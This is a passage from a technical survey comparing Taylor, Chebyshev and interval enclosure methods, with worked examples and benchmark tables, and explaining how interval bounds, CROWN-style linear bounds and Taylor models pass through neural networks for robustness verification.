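or 1, x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x and so on. Each of them stays between −1 and 1. To build a model of degree n, a program evaluates the function at n + 1 points that lie closer together near the ends of the interval, and finds the polynomial that passes through those values.

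Brisebarre and Joldes (2010), in *Chebyshev Interpolation Polynomial-based Tools for Rigorous Computing*, explain the advantage with a formula that covers both kinds of polynomial. If a polynomial matches f at the points y₀, …, yₙ, its error at x is

f⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(ξ)/(n + 1)! · (x − y₀)(x − y₁) … (x − yₙ)

for some ξ in the interval. A Taylor polynomial is the special case in which all the points coincide. With all of them at 0, the product reaches 1 at the ends of [−1, 1]. With the Chebyshev points it never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, and no other choice of points does better. At degree 10, this makes the error bound 1,024 times smaller.

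The Chebyshev polynomial is also close to the best possible one. Its largest error is at most 3.72 times that of the best polynomial of the same degree at degree 15, and at most 4.93 times at degree 100. The rules for sums and products are much the same as for Taylor models, but finding the coefficients of a basic function takes work that grows with n² instead of n.

Switching from Taylor to Chebyshev shrinks the remainder by a factor of 2ⁿ, while halving the domain shrinks a Taylor remainder by 2ⁿ⁺¹. Unless the Taylor series fails to converge, the switch is therefore worth slightly less than one halving of the domain. That saving is small in one variable but much larger in ten, where halving every side produces 1,024 boxes.

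Bounding high derivatives remains a problem with both Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials. To check a very accurate approximation of arctan on [−0.9, 0.9], Brisebarre and Joldes would in theory have needed a Taylor polynomial of degree 120, but in practice its computed remainder was too wide to be useful. A Chebyshev model of degree 60 worked. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 15 was accurate to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the program could only prove that its error was below 0.005.

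### Functions with poles near the real line

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is smooth at every real x, but its Taylor series at 0 converges only within a radius of π, or about 3.14. The denominator is zero at the complex points x = πi and x = −πi, so the function grows without bound near them. Such points are called poles, and a Taylor series converges only inside the largest disc around its expansion point that contains none, even if we use only real values of x.

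Neumaier had described the resulting problem in 2002, using 1/(1 + x + 100x²) on [−0.1, 0.1]. The function's poles are exactly 0.1 from zero, so its Taylor series does not converge at the ends of the interval, and the bounds get worse as the order rises. A centred form also gives an enclosure more than three times as wide as the one from plain interval arithmetic.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, turn this into a theorem about how wide a set each kind of polynomial can cover. Let r be the distance from the expansion point to the nearest pair of poles, and let the interval have half-width h. At a high enough degree n, the error of the Taylor polynomial is at least

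(c/n) · (h/r)ⁿ⁺¹

for some constant c. If h is larger than r, this grows without limit as n increases. For a fixed tolerance, the largest half-width that a Taylor polynomial can cover is roughly r · (tolerance)¹ᐟⁿ, which approaches r at high degrees but never gets past it.

For a Chebyshev polynomial, the region that has to be free of poles is an ellipse around the interval, and the ellipse can be as thin as necessary. As long as the poles are off the interval itself, some ellipse fits between them, and the error shrinks by a constant factor with each degree. For poles directly above and below the midpoint, that factor is close to

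r/h + √(1 + r²/h²),

which is greater than 1 for every h. Wider intervals bring the factor closer to 1 and so need a higher degree, roughly in proportion to h/r, but no width is out of reach.

The sigmoid on [−4, 4] shows both effects, since 4 is larger than π. The table gives the sizes of the terms that each polynomial of degree 10 contributes. (Apart from the constant ½, only odd terms occur.)

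| Term | Taylor, at x = 4 | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.559 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.0944 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 0.0215 |
| 7 | 3.45 | 0.00504 |
| 9 | 5.60 | 0.00113 |

The Taylor terms grow by a factor of about (4/π)² = 1.62 from one row to the next, while the Chebyshev terms shrink more than fourfold. The largest error is 3.46 for Taylor and 0.00044 for Chebyshev. The sigmoid only varies between 0.018 and 0.982 on this interval, so a constant would approximate it much better than the Taylor polynomial does. At degree 32, the Taylor error is about 700 and the Chebyshev error is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

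Xie and Alanwar also measured how wide an interval around 0 their program could cover with a proven error below 10⁻⁶.

| Degree | Taylor, half-width | Chebyshev, half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.42 | about 2.7 |
| 32 | 2.08 | 5.1 |
| 48 | 2.37 | 5.7 |

The Taylor column stays below π, and at degree 48 it is within 1% of the predicted limit. The Chebyshev column passes π at about degree 20. It then grows more slowly than the theorem allows, presumably because the program's proven error bounds are looser than the true errors.

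The position of the poles depends on how steep the function is. A sigmoid that switches ten times as abruptly has its poles ten times closer, at a distance of 0.314, and the limit for Taylor polynomials shrinks by the same factor. The limit is smallest when the interval is centred on the switch and grows as the centre moves away. For tanh the poles lie at ±πi/2, so the limit is half that of the standard sigmoid.

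Taylor methods can still be useful for such functions, because the theorem applies to high degrees. With a loose tolerance, a low-degree Taylor polynomial may cover a set somewhat wider than r. Splitting also helps. If we cut [−4, 4] in half, each piece has a half-width of 2, and its midpoint is √(2² + π²) = 3.72 from the poles, so both Taylor series converge. On an oscillator with a rational damping term, Xie and Alanwar found that a Taylor method with splitting could match the Chebyshev method using 1.4 to 3 times as many runs. The number of runs could grow faster if several variables needed splitting at once.

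### Where the choice of polynomial hardly matters

If the function is itself a polynomial, a program that keeps enough terms doesn't need to approximate it. Xie and Alanwar ran both versions of their method on two polynomial systems 280 times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

Sine, cosine and the exponential have no poles in the complex plane, so their Taylor series converge on every interval. For these functions, Chebyshev polynomials can cover an interval at most twice as wide as Taylor polynomials can at the same degree and tolerance, which saves at most one halving of the interval.

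Chebyshev polynomials also help little when the function goes to infinity at a point on the real line, as the force of gravity does at zero distance. A valid set can't contain that point, so the Taylor disc always covers the set. In an orbit problem with such a singularity, Chebyshev polynomials allowed a starting set only 2% wider.

The choice matters little for sigmoids and tanh on narrow intervals, where h is far below r and both errors are tiny. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the scaling theorem doesn't cover intervals that contain zero, and polynomials of any kind approximate the kink slowly. On other intervals, ReLU is linear and both methods are exact.

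Even with poles nearby, a better polynomial for one function improves a long computation much less than one might expect from the theorem. Xie and Alanwar's program replaces each sigmoid or rational term with a one-variable polynomial, which it then inserts into a polynomial zonotope. At degree 4, the Chebyshev error bound can be 16 times smaller for a single function, but over whole runs of the damped oscillator and a system with a sigmoid switch, the Chebyshev version could start from sets only 9% to 22% wider. The program stores the accumulated remainders as an axis-aligned box, so wrapping limits both versions. Gains were somewhat larger in tests on neural-network controllers.

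An earlier round of the same experiments showed an advantage of 33% to 38% over the Taylor version. Much of that advantage arose because the Taylor version's error bounds for the sigmoid-type functions were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors. When Xie and Alanwar tightened those bounds, the advantage fell to between 9% and 22%.

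## Side-by-side tests on known functions

The scaling theorem doesn't determine how much a Taylor model gains on a box of ordinary size. Researchers measure this by running several methods on a function whose range they know, or can estimate closely, and comparing the widths of the resulting bounds.

### Functions with strong cancellation

For Neumaier's expression 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), which is always zero, the gain fades on wider domains. On [−r, r], the width of the enclosure is of order r for plain intervals, r² for a centred form and rᵈ⁺¹ for a Taylor model of odd order d. Working out the enclosures gives these widths:

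| r | Plain intervals | Centred form | Taylor model, order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.081 | 0.0000042 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 34 | 16 |

(Neumaier's formula puts the upper end of the plain enclosure at 0.02 for r = 0.1. That is a slip, since the interval rules give 2/(1 − r) − 2, or 0.22.)

The Taylor enclosure is exactly rᵈ times as wide as the plain one. Order 5 therefore narrows the enclosure by a factor of 100,000 at r = 0.1, but only 32 at r = 0.5 and 1.7 at r = 0.9. Raising the order still helps at r = 0.9, but slowly, with order 21 narrowing the enclosure by a factor of nine.

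Gritton's second problem, a less artificial example from chemical engineering, is to find the 18 real roots that a degree-18 polynomial has between −12 and 8. Near x = 1.36, terms as large as 103,000 cancel to leave about 0.03. Kearfott and Arazyan, in *Taylor Series Models in Deterministic Global Optimization*, used COSY to bound the polynomial on intervals around that point. The last row of the table comes from sampling, so the true range may be slightly wider.

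| Method | Domain width 2 | Domain width 0.2 | Domain width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 4,100,000 | 322,000 | 2,765 |
| Taylor model, degree 1 | 3,460,000 | 1,760 | 12.7 |
| Taylor model, degree 2 | 1,080,000 | 70.3 | 0.0925 |
| Taylor model, degree 5 | 46,800 | 0.816 | 0.0427 |
| Taylor model, degree 10 | 3,200 | 0.809 | 0.0427 |
| Sampled range | 2,640 | 0.562 | 0.0403 |

(For plain intervals at width 0.02, the paper's own table has 265, but its text gives the enclosure as [−1381, 1384].)

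At width 0.2, the degree-5 Taylor model gives an enclosure about 400,000 times narrower than plain interval arithmetic does. Degree 10 hardly improves on this, because most of the remaining excess width comes from bounding the polynomial's range.

The polynomial has a root near 1.381, and a root-finding program has to show that [1.35, 1.37] doesn't contain another one. The degree-5 Taylor model did this in one evaluation, with a lower bound of 0.009. Plain interval arithmetic excluded zero only on pieces about 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide, so covering the whole interval would take about 100,000 of them.

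### Functions where Taylor models tie or lose

Plain interval arithmetic is exact for (1 + x)⁴ because x occurs only once. A Taylor model expands the formula, which repeats x and creates a dependency problem. On [−0.5, 0.5], the true range is [0.0625, 5.0625]. A Taylor model of order 4 has no remainder, but evaluating its polynomial in Horner form gives [−3.0625, 5.0625].

Some functions contain dependency but little cancellation. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x). On [−0.1, 0.1], the plain enclosure is 66% too wide, a centred form is 15% too wide, and a high-order Taylor model is 6% too wide. The centred form therefore provides most of the Taylor model's improvement over the plain enclosure.

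Plain intervals give tighter bounds than Taylor models on 1/(1 + x + 100x²) over [−0.1, 0.1], where nearby poles make the Taylor bounds worse as the order rises. The true range is [0.476, 1.003], and plain intervals give [0.476, 1.111].

Large coefficients can keep Taylor models from benefiting much from cancellation, even when there is plenty of it. Neumaier's example is the average of sin x, sin 2x, …, sin nx. With n = 10, the sines start to cancel substantially once x ranges over about [−0.63, 0.63]. But at the ends of that interval, the series for sin 10x contains a term of size 82, even though the sine never exceeds 1.

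Other methods can do better on wide domains. *Interval superposition arithmetic* divides each variable's range into pieces and encloses the function using sums of one-variable step functions. *Interval Superposition Arithmetic for Guaranteed Parameter Estimation* (2018) compares it with Taylor models of orders 1 and 2 on

exp(sin x₁ + sin x₂ cos x₂).

The Taylor models were tighter when both variables ranged over [0, 0.1]. Superposition was tighter on large domains, in a test with x₂ ranges as wide as [0, 20]. *Interval Superposition Arithmetic* (2016) also reports that superposition often beats Taylor models on wider domains.

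### Fourteen functions from another field

Researchers picked these examples to make a point or because they had already caused trouble, so the examples don't show how often each case comes up in practice. Althoff, Grebenyuk and Kochdumper (2018), in *Implementation of Taylor Models in CORA 2018*, tried to reduce this bias by taking 14 functions from a paper on rounding errors. CORA is a MATLAB toolbox for computing reachable sets. The functions have one to six variables, and the input intervals are wide, such as [−4.5, −0.3] and [−10, 8]. The inputs are still somewhat arbitrary, because the same six intervals serve for all the functions, whatever their variables stand for.

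The table shows seven of the functions. Each entry is the total excess at both ends, as a percentage of the true width. "Intersection" means the overlap of the plain enclosure and the Taylor enclosure. For the last column, the program splits the domain and expands the polynomial again around the middle of each piece. All the Taylor models have order 10.

| Function (variables) | Plain intervals | Affine | Taylor | Intersection | Taylor with splitting |
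|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin (1) | 0 | 277 | 308 | 0 | 0.4 |
| bspline3 (1) | 0 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| himmilbeau (2) | 123 | 229 | 195 | 118 | 0.03 |
| rigidBody2 (3) | 26 | 27 | 15 | 15 | 0.05 |
| turbine1 (3) | 243 | 391 | 52 | 5 | 5 |
| turbine2 (3) | 241 | 351 | 104 | 56 | 3 |
| kepler2 (6) | 288 | 145 | 74 | 74 | 0.04 |

Without splitting, the order-10 Taylor models were tighter than plain intervals on seven of the 14 functions and looser on the other seven. CORA's affine arithmetic, a Taylor model of order 1, was tighter than plain intervals on only three. The affine arithmetic in INTLAB, Rump's MATLAB toolbox, was never looser than plain intervals.

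A plain evaluation took 0.1 to 0.35 milliseconds. The order-10 models took between 29 and 412 times as long, and the slowest function needed six seconds with splitting. Some of this time is MATLAB overhead. Flow*, which is written in C++, usually took under 5 milliseconds. CORA ignores floating-point rounding, so its enclosures are not strictly guaranteed, though this should hardly affect the widths.

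CORA split the domain only for its polynomial methods, so the strong Taylor model results in the last column are not directly comparable with those for plain intervals. On the himmilbeau function, splitting took 139 milliseconds, enough time for about 950 plain interval evaluations. Plain intervals might also have done well with the same amount of splitting, as they did on Rump's hyperbolic sine example.

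Intersecting the two enclosures gives the best trade-off between tightness and computing time in these tests. On turbine1, the Taylor model has a good lower bound and a poor upper one, while plain intervals have the reverse. Their intersection is only 5% too wide and takes 127 milliseconds, against 124 for the Taylor model alone. At order 5, the intersection takes 75 milliseconds and is 23% too wide, which is still tighter than the order-10 Taylor model at 52%. Althoff and colleagues conclude that combining several simple methods is usually better than relying on one precise method.

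Results on the two turbine functions also depend heavily on the program. On turbine1, Flow*'s excess rose from about 3,300% at order 2 to about 28 million percent at order 10. Althoff and colleagues suspect that the usual error formula for reciprocals is the cause. In their example, 1/(0.45 + 0.35x) takes values between 1.25 and 10 for x in [−1, 1]. At order 6, the true error of the Taylor polynomial is at most about 1.7, but the formula bounds it by 64,339. CORA switches to an exact expression for the error when the usual formula gives a bound this poor.

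### Tests inside global optimisation

For a program that searches for a minimum or a root, the number of boxes and the total time matter more than the width of any one enclosure. In *Range Bounding with Taylor Models for Global Optimization*, Makino and Berz ran the same branch-and-bound search with three kinds of bounds. The Taylor version used the linear dominated bounder and a bounder for convex quadratics near minima. The table gives the number of steps.

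| Function | Plain intervals | Centred form | Taylor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + x⁵ − x⁴ on [0, 1] | 12,471 | 145 | 17 |
| Beale function, two variables | 3,407 | 3,285 | 353 |

On the first function, plain intervals also left 2,591 tiny boxes around the minimum that the search couldn't discard. The Taylor version left one.

A harder test was to find the lowest-energy arrangement of a few atoms. With four atoms and six unknown coordinates, the Taylor version took 89 seconds, while GlobSol, Kearfott's interval program, took 5,833 seconds in its standard mode. With five atoms and nine coordinates, the Taylor version took 26 minutes, and GlobSol had not finished after three days. These results are impressive, but the search started from small boxes around the expected answer, with no side longer than 0.2 in the nine-variable problem.

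Kearfott and Arazyan found almost no gain from Taylor models on a system of six equations of degree 4 in six unknowns, which GlobSol had failed to solve. For the first equation, on a box with sides of length 1, plain intervals gave a width of 6.85, the degree-4 Taylor model 8.49 and sampling 6.24. With sides of 0.1, the widths were 0.59, 0.53 and 0.51. Plain intervals were already close to the sampled range, so overestimation was probably not why GlobSol had failed. The version of COSY they used evaluated x² as x · x, which made its Taylor bounds slightly too wide.

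Taylor models can help with systems of equations in another way. Interval versions of Newton's method first combine the equations so that each new one depends mainly on a single variable. Kearfott and Walster (2002), in *Symbolic Preconditioning with Taylor Models*, illustrate the problem with

x₁³ − x₂³ = 0 and x₁³ + x₂³ = 2.1,

where both variables start in [0.7, 1.3]. Adding the equations eliminates x₂. But if the program has already replaced the derivatives with intervals, the x₂ parts no longer cancel, and the Newton step returns [0.667, 1.401], which is wider than the starting interval. If it adds the polynomials first, x₂ disappears and one step gives about [1.0098, 1.0341]. The solution is 1.0164. (The paper prints [1.0032, 1.0114], which doesn't contain the solution.)

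Kearfott and Walster then tried this on a system with five unknowns that GlobSol could solve only very slowly.

| Where the program used Taylor models | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 121,151 | 1,762 |
| Bounding the equations | 8,422 | 1,259 |
| Newton step | 3,562 | 154 |
| Both | 2,961 | 395 |

Bounding the equations with Taylor models cut the number of boxes 14-fold but the time by only 29%, because each Taylor evaluation took about 65 times as long as an interval evaluation. Using Taylor models in the Newton step made the search 11 times faster. The next larger version of the problem, with seven unknowns, was still unsolved after 200,000 boxes.

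### When the extra cost pays

A Taylor model is worth trying when cancellation between large terms makes plain intervals far too wide. Kearfott and Walster suggest checking for overestimation by comparing the plain enclosure with function values at random points. For the degree-18 polynomial on an interval of width 0.2, the plain enclosure was more than 500,000 times as wide as the sampled range. For the six-variable quartic it was about 1.1 times as wide, so no method could have narrowed it much. The final bounds are still safe because the sampling only guides the choice of method.

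The domain also has to be narrow enough for the terms of the polynomial to shrink quickly with their degree. How narrow depends on the function. A half-width of 0.5 was fine for Neumaier's zero expression, but 0.1 was too wide for 1/(1 + x + 100x²). Neumaier proposes raising the order one step at a time, intersecting the results, and stopping when the enclosure is good enough or a further step no longer improves it by about a factor of two. If the terms at the edge of the box don't shrink, splitting the box or using plain intervals is better.

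The reduction in boxes must also make up for the extra computing time. When each evaluation takes 65 times as long, a Taylor model that cuts the number of boxes by a factor of 14 barely matches the total time of plain interval arithmetic, and only because the search also spends time on other work. A program that computes a Taylor model anyway should intersect the result with the plain enclosure, since this adds almost no computing time.

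The successes all involve at most nine variables and short formulas chosen for testing. We can't infer from them how Taylor models behave on a function with hundreds of inputs and thousands of nested operations, such as a neural network that classifies images.

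## How intervals, linear bounds and Taylor models pass through a neural network

A program can carry a box of inputs through a neural network one layer at a time. For each neuron it can store two numbers, two linear functions of the input, or a polynomial with an error interval. A network with two neurons is enough to compare these options:

f(x) = tanh(x + 0.5) − tanh(x − 0.5), with x in [−0.2, 0.2].

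The function f peaks at x = 0, and its true range is about [0.8957, 0.9242]. Each tanh term rises by about 0.31 across the interval, but the two rise nearly together, so their difference changes little.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a form of it suited to large networks. For a layer of weighted sums Wx + b, the program stores the box as lists of midpoints μ and radii r. The new midpoints are Wμ + b, and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid never decrease, so the program applies the function to both ends of each interval. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

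In the example, the first neuron's input lies in [0.3, 0.7] and its output in [0.291, 0.604]. The second neuron's output lies in [−0.604, −0.291]. Subtracting the second output interval from the first gives [0.583, 1.209], which is 22 times as wide as the true range.

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of the excess by merging the last layer with the property to be proved. Suppose the right class has the score 2h₁ + h₂ and another class has h₁ + h₂, with h₁ in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 5]. Bounding the scores separately gives [2, 9] and [1, 7], which overlap. Subtracting the formulas first leaves h₁, which is at least 1, so the right class always scores higher. This works only for the last layer, because an activation function follows every earlier layer.

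Despite its loose bounds, the method is still widely used for training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods for training provably robust networks are based on it.

### One neuron between two lines

Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions. Weighted sums of linear functions are linear, so only the activation functions need approximating. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which does this for any activation function that fits between two lines.

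For positive inputs, tanh bends downwards, so the chord between the two ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For negative inputs, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. If the input range contains zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point to the right of zero, which the program finds by bisection. The lower line starts at the right end and is tangent to the curve at a point to the left of zero. If the range doesn't contain the tangent point for one of these lines, the chord replaces that line.

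With the tangents at the midpoints, the lines for the example are

0.4478 + 0.7826x ≤ tanh(x + 0.5) ≤ 0.4621 + 0.7864x,

−0.4621 + 0.7864x ≤ tanh(x − 0.5) ≤ −0.4478 + 0.7826x.

To bound f from above, the program subtracts the second neuron's lower line from the first neuron's upper line. The x terms cancel, leaving 0.9242. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower bound of 0.8957. These two bounds match the exact range to the digits shown.

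The result is exact only because of the symmetry. On [0, 0.2], f has the same range, but the method gives [0.8957, 0.9314], which is 25% too wide.

### The backward pass

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron in that layer with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then multiplies out the weights, which makes the bound linear in the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the inputs are left. A linear function c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, so the final upper bound is the function's value at the centre of the box plus the sum of |aᵢ| times the half-width of xᵢ over all inputs.

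Going backwards tightens the bounds because the program adds up the coefficients of all the routes from a neuron to the output before it chooses a line to bound that neuron. If a neuron affects the output through two routes with coefficients 3 and −2, the program bounds it once, with coefficient 1. Interval propagation bounds the two routes separately, so their widths add up as if the coefficient were 5.

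The lines for a neuron depend on the range of its input, so the program must first run a backward pass for every neuron in every earlier layer. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. For m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate about m²n³ operations.

### Choosing the lines for ReLU

A ReLU neuron needs no approximation if the range [l, u] of its input z lies on one side of zero, because the function is linear there. Otherwise the neuron is called unstable. As *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains, the tightest upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), while the lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1.

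Bollig's network for the larger of two numbers shows how this works:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

With both inputs in [0, 1], only the first neuron is unstable, and its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The other two terms are exactly x₂ and 0. The upper bound on the output is therefore (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic gave a bound of 2 and needed a split to reach 1.5.

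The best lower slope depends on what we want to prove. To show that the output is never less than x₁, we need α = 1, because the lower bound on their difference is then (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = 0. With α = 0, the bound is x₂ − x₁, which can be as low as −1. To show that the output is never less than x₂, we need α = 0.

Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 if u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU curve. For Bollig's network this rule gives α = 1, which proves the first property but not the second. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* notes more generally that the lines that fit each neuron best may not give the tightest final bound. A later version called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final bound directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) calls such linear bounds the basis of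 state-of-the-art network verification.

### Taylor models, one layer at a time

A Taylor model can pass through a network in much the same way, but from the inputs forwards. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, describe the steps for one layer:

1. Compute the weighted sums with Taylor model arithmetic.
2. Bound the range of each sum, which is the input range of one neuron.
3. Find a polynomial for the activation function on that range, with an interval for its error.
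4. Insert the Taylor model of the sum into that polynomial, move terms above the chosen order into the remainder, and add the polynomial's own error.

For the example at order 2, the models are

tanh(x + 0.5): 0.4621 + 0.7864x − 0.3634x², remainder ±0.0018

tanh(x − 0.5): −0.4621 + 0.7864x + 0.3634x², remainder ±0.0018.

The remainders come from Taylor's theorem. The third derivative of tanh is at most 1.364 in size on [0.3, 0.7], and 1.364 · 0.2³/6 is about 0.0018. Subtracting the models gives

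f(x) = 0.9242 − 0.7269x² ± 0.0036.

The linear terms cancel, as they did in the linear bounds, and the remainders add up. The table compares the resulting enclosures on both domains. The order-2 row uses the exact range of the quadratic polynomial.

| Method | x in [−0.2, 0.2] | x in [0, 0.2] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0.583, 1.209] | [0.753, 1.066] |
| Linear bounds | [0.8957, 0.9242] | [0.8957, 0.9314] |
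| Taylor model, order 1 | [0.8934, 0.9242] | [0.8951, 0.9314] |
| Taylor model, order 2 | [0.8915, 0.9279] | [0.8952, 0.9247] |
| True range | [0.8957, 0.9242] | [0.8957, 0.9242] |

On the symmetric domain, the order-2 model's range is 27% too wide, and wider than the one from the linear bounds. On [0, 0.2] it is only 3% too wide, but this depends on how the quadratic's range is bounded. Evaluating the quadratic term by term raises the upper bound to 0.9317, slightly above the linear one.

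The order-2 model also keeps the hump's shape, which a range doesn't show. On [−0.2, 0.2], the linear bounds are two horizontal lines 0.0286 apart, while the Taylor model follows the hump in a band 0.0073 thick. If the next step adds 0.7x², as might happen when the network controls a system whose state is x, the true range of the sum is [0.9237, 0.9242]. The linear bounds give [0.8957, 0.9522], while the Taylor model gives [0.9195, 0.9279] because the quadratic terms nearly cancel. This cancellation is the main argument for using Taylor models on controllers, where the output acts on the same state that produced it.

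A full quadratic in the 784 pixels of a small image has 308,505 coefficients. Degrees also multiply from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues extended CROWN to quadratic bounds, but a quadratic function of a quadratic has degree four, so their program carries quadratic bounds back only one layer and then bounds the result by maximising it over a box. To keep that maximisation easy, it uses a quadratic only for the upper or lower bound, whichever has the right curvature, and a line for the other. A Taylor model avoids the growth in degree by truncating the polynomial, which widens the remainder at every layer.

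### Keeping the remainders from growing

Wrapping enlarges remainders in a network just as it does in an orbit calculation. Suppose two neurons have errors e₁ and e₂ within ±0.1. The next layer computes e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, and the output adds them to get 2e₁, which lies within ±0.2. A program that stores an interval after each layer gets ±0.2 for both intermediate errors and ±0.4 for the output.

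POLAR reduces this by keeping the remainders symbolic. It stores each layer's error box with the matrix of weights that later layers apply to it, and converts the product to an interval only when it has to compute a numerical bound. This works for the linear part of each activation polynomial, but errors that pass through the higher-order terms still go into an ordinary interval. This extra tracking makes the running time grow with the square of the number of layers, as in CROWN, whereas the running time of plain Taylor models grows linearly. CROWN's backward pass gets the same cancellation by adding up the coefficients before computing any bounds.

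### Polynomials for a function with a kink

ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there. On a range that contains zero, a program has to get its polynomial some other way. POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values. To approximate a function g on [a, b] at order k, the program evaluates g at k + 1 evenly spaced points z₀, …, zₖ and forms

p(z) = the sum of g(zₛ) · C(k, s) · tˢ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ˢ, with t = (z − a)/(b − a).

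These are the same weights as in the Bernstein bounder, but here they build an approximation instead of bounding a polynomial that already exists.

For a convex function such as ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial p never falls below the function. Huang and colleagues prove that for ReLU the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). The program can therefore lower p by p(0)/2 and use a remainder of ±p(0)/2, without estimating the error by sampling.

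On [−1, 1], the order-2 polynomial is (z + 1)²/4 and the gap at the kink is 0.25. In Bollig's network, using this polynomial lowers the upper bound on the output from 1.5 to 1.25 if the program finds the polynomial's exact maximum. Evaluating it term by term around the midpoint of the box gives 1.5 again. The gap shrinks slowly as the order rises, to 0.123 at order 10 and 0.040 at order 100. Quadrupling the order roughly halves it.

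Bernstein polynomials also work for smooth activations on ranges too wide for a Taylor series to converge, but there too their error falls slowly as the degree rises. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4], Xie and Alanwar measured an error of 0.092 at degree 4 and 0.019 at degree 32. The Chebyshev error was already 0.031 at degree 4. On narrow ranges a Taylor polynomial usually has a smaller proven error than a Bernstein one, so POLAR computes both for each neuron and keeps whichever gives the narrower remainder after step 4. Comparing them earlier could mislead, because the polynomial with the smaller error may be steeper and so magnify errors from earlier layers more.

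*ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019), an earlier method from some of the same researchers, fits one Bernstein polynomial to the whole network, ignoring its layers. To bound the error, it measures the gap between the polynomial and the network at sample points, then adds an allowance for the space between those points. The allowance uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep a function can be. This works for any mixture of activation functions. But fitting the polynomial requires evaluating the network on a grid of points. At degree 3 in each input, that takes 4,096 evaluations for six inputs and about 10¹² for twenty.

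### Where linear bounds and Taylor models coincide

An order-1 Taylor model c + Ax, with a remainder from −r to r, places the output between two linear bounds with the same slope, c + Ax − r and c + Ax + r. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this equivalence to combine Taylor models with linear bounds.

For ReLU on [−1, 1], the order-1 Bernstein polynomial is (z + 1)/2, which is at most 1/2 above ReLU. Lowering this line by 1/4 and allowing an error of ±1/4 gives a band between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. Fast-Lin, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a special case of CROWN, uses the same two lines.

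Sharing a slope gives up some tightness. With the band above, the best lower bound on max(x₁, x₂) − x₁ in Bollig's network is −0.5, whereas α = 1 gives zero. Forward propagation of an order-1 Taylor model also has to fix the band for each neuron before there is any information about how later layers will use that neuron. Shen and Chou therefore found forward propagation of linear Taylor models through a network too loose, and higher orders too computationally demanding and hard to run as matrix operations on a graphics processor.

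One approach uses CROWN for the network and Taylor models for the physical system around it. It requires CROWN's upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that the result is again a Taylor model, and treats the remainder of the incoming Taylor model as an extra set of inputs to the network. This preserves the dependence on the starting state through the network. Earlier combinations of the two methods usually lost that dependence by first converting the Taylor model to a box.

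### Expanding the whole network at once

For smooth activations, a program can also skip the layers and apply Taylor's theorem to the network as a single function. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, had used only the simplest version, a Lipschitz constant for the whole network combined with branch and bound. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, extend this to second order. For an input c + δ near a centre c, they prove that

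f(c + δ) ≤ f(c) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + (L₃/6) · |δ|³.

Here g is the list of first derivatives at c, H is the table of second derivatives, and L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the second derivatives can change anywhere. The program computes g and H for the whole network by automatic differentiation, so they already include all the cancellation between neurons up to second order. This computation has no intermediate remainders, so it causes no wrapping.

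Maximising the right-hand side exactly is hard, so Entesari and Fazlyab bound each term separately. If δ has length at most ε, the result is

f(c) + |g|ε + ½λε² + L₃ε³/6,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H (the strongest upward curvature in any direction), or zero if that is negative. Applying the same formula to −f gives a lower bound.

Two simpler bounds use less information. One is f(c) + L₁ε, where L₁ bounds the slope, and the other is f(c) + |g|ε + ½L₂ε², where L₂ bounds the curvature. In the tanh example, adding the two neurons' derivative bounds gives L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1.54 and L₃ = 4.

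| Information at the centre | Enclosure of f on [−0.2, 0.2] |
|---|---|
| Value only | [0.524, 1.324] |
| Value and slope | [0.8934, 0.9550] |
| Value, slope and curvature | [0.8898, 0.9296] |

The second-order bound has the best upper end but not the best lower end. Entesari and Fazlyab show that it is at least as good as the first-order one when

ε ≤ (3/L₃) · (L₂ − λ).

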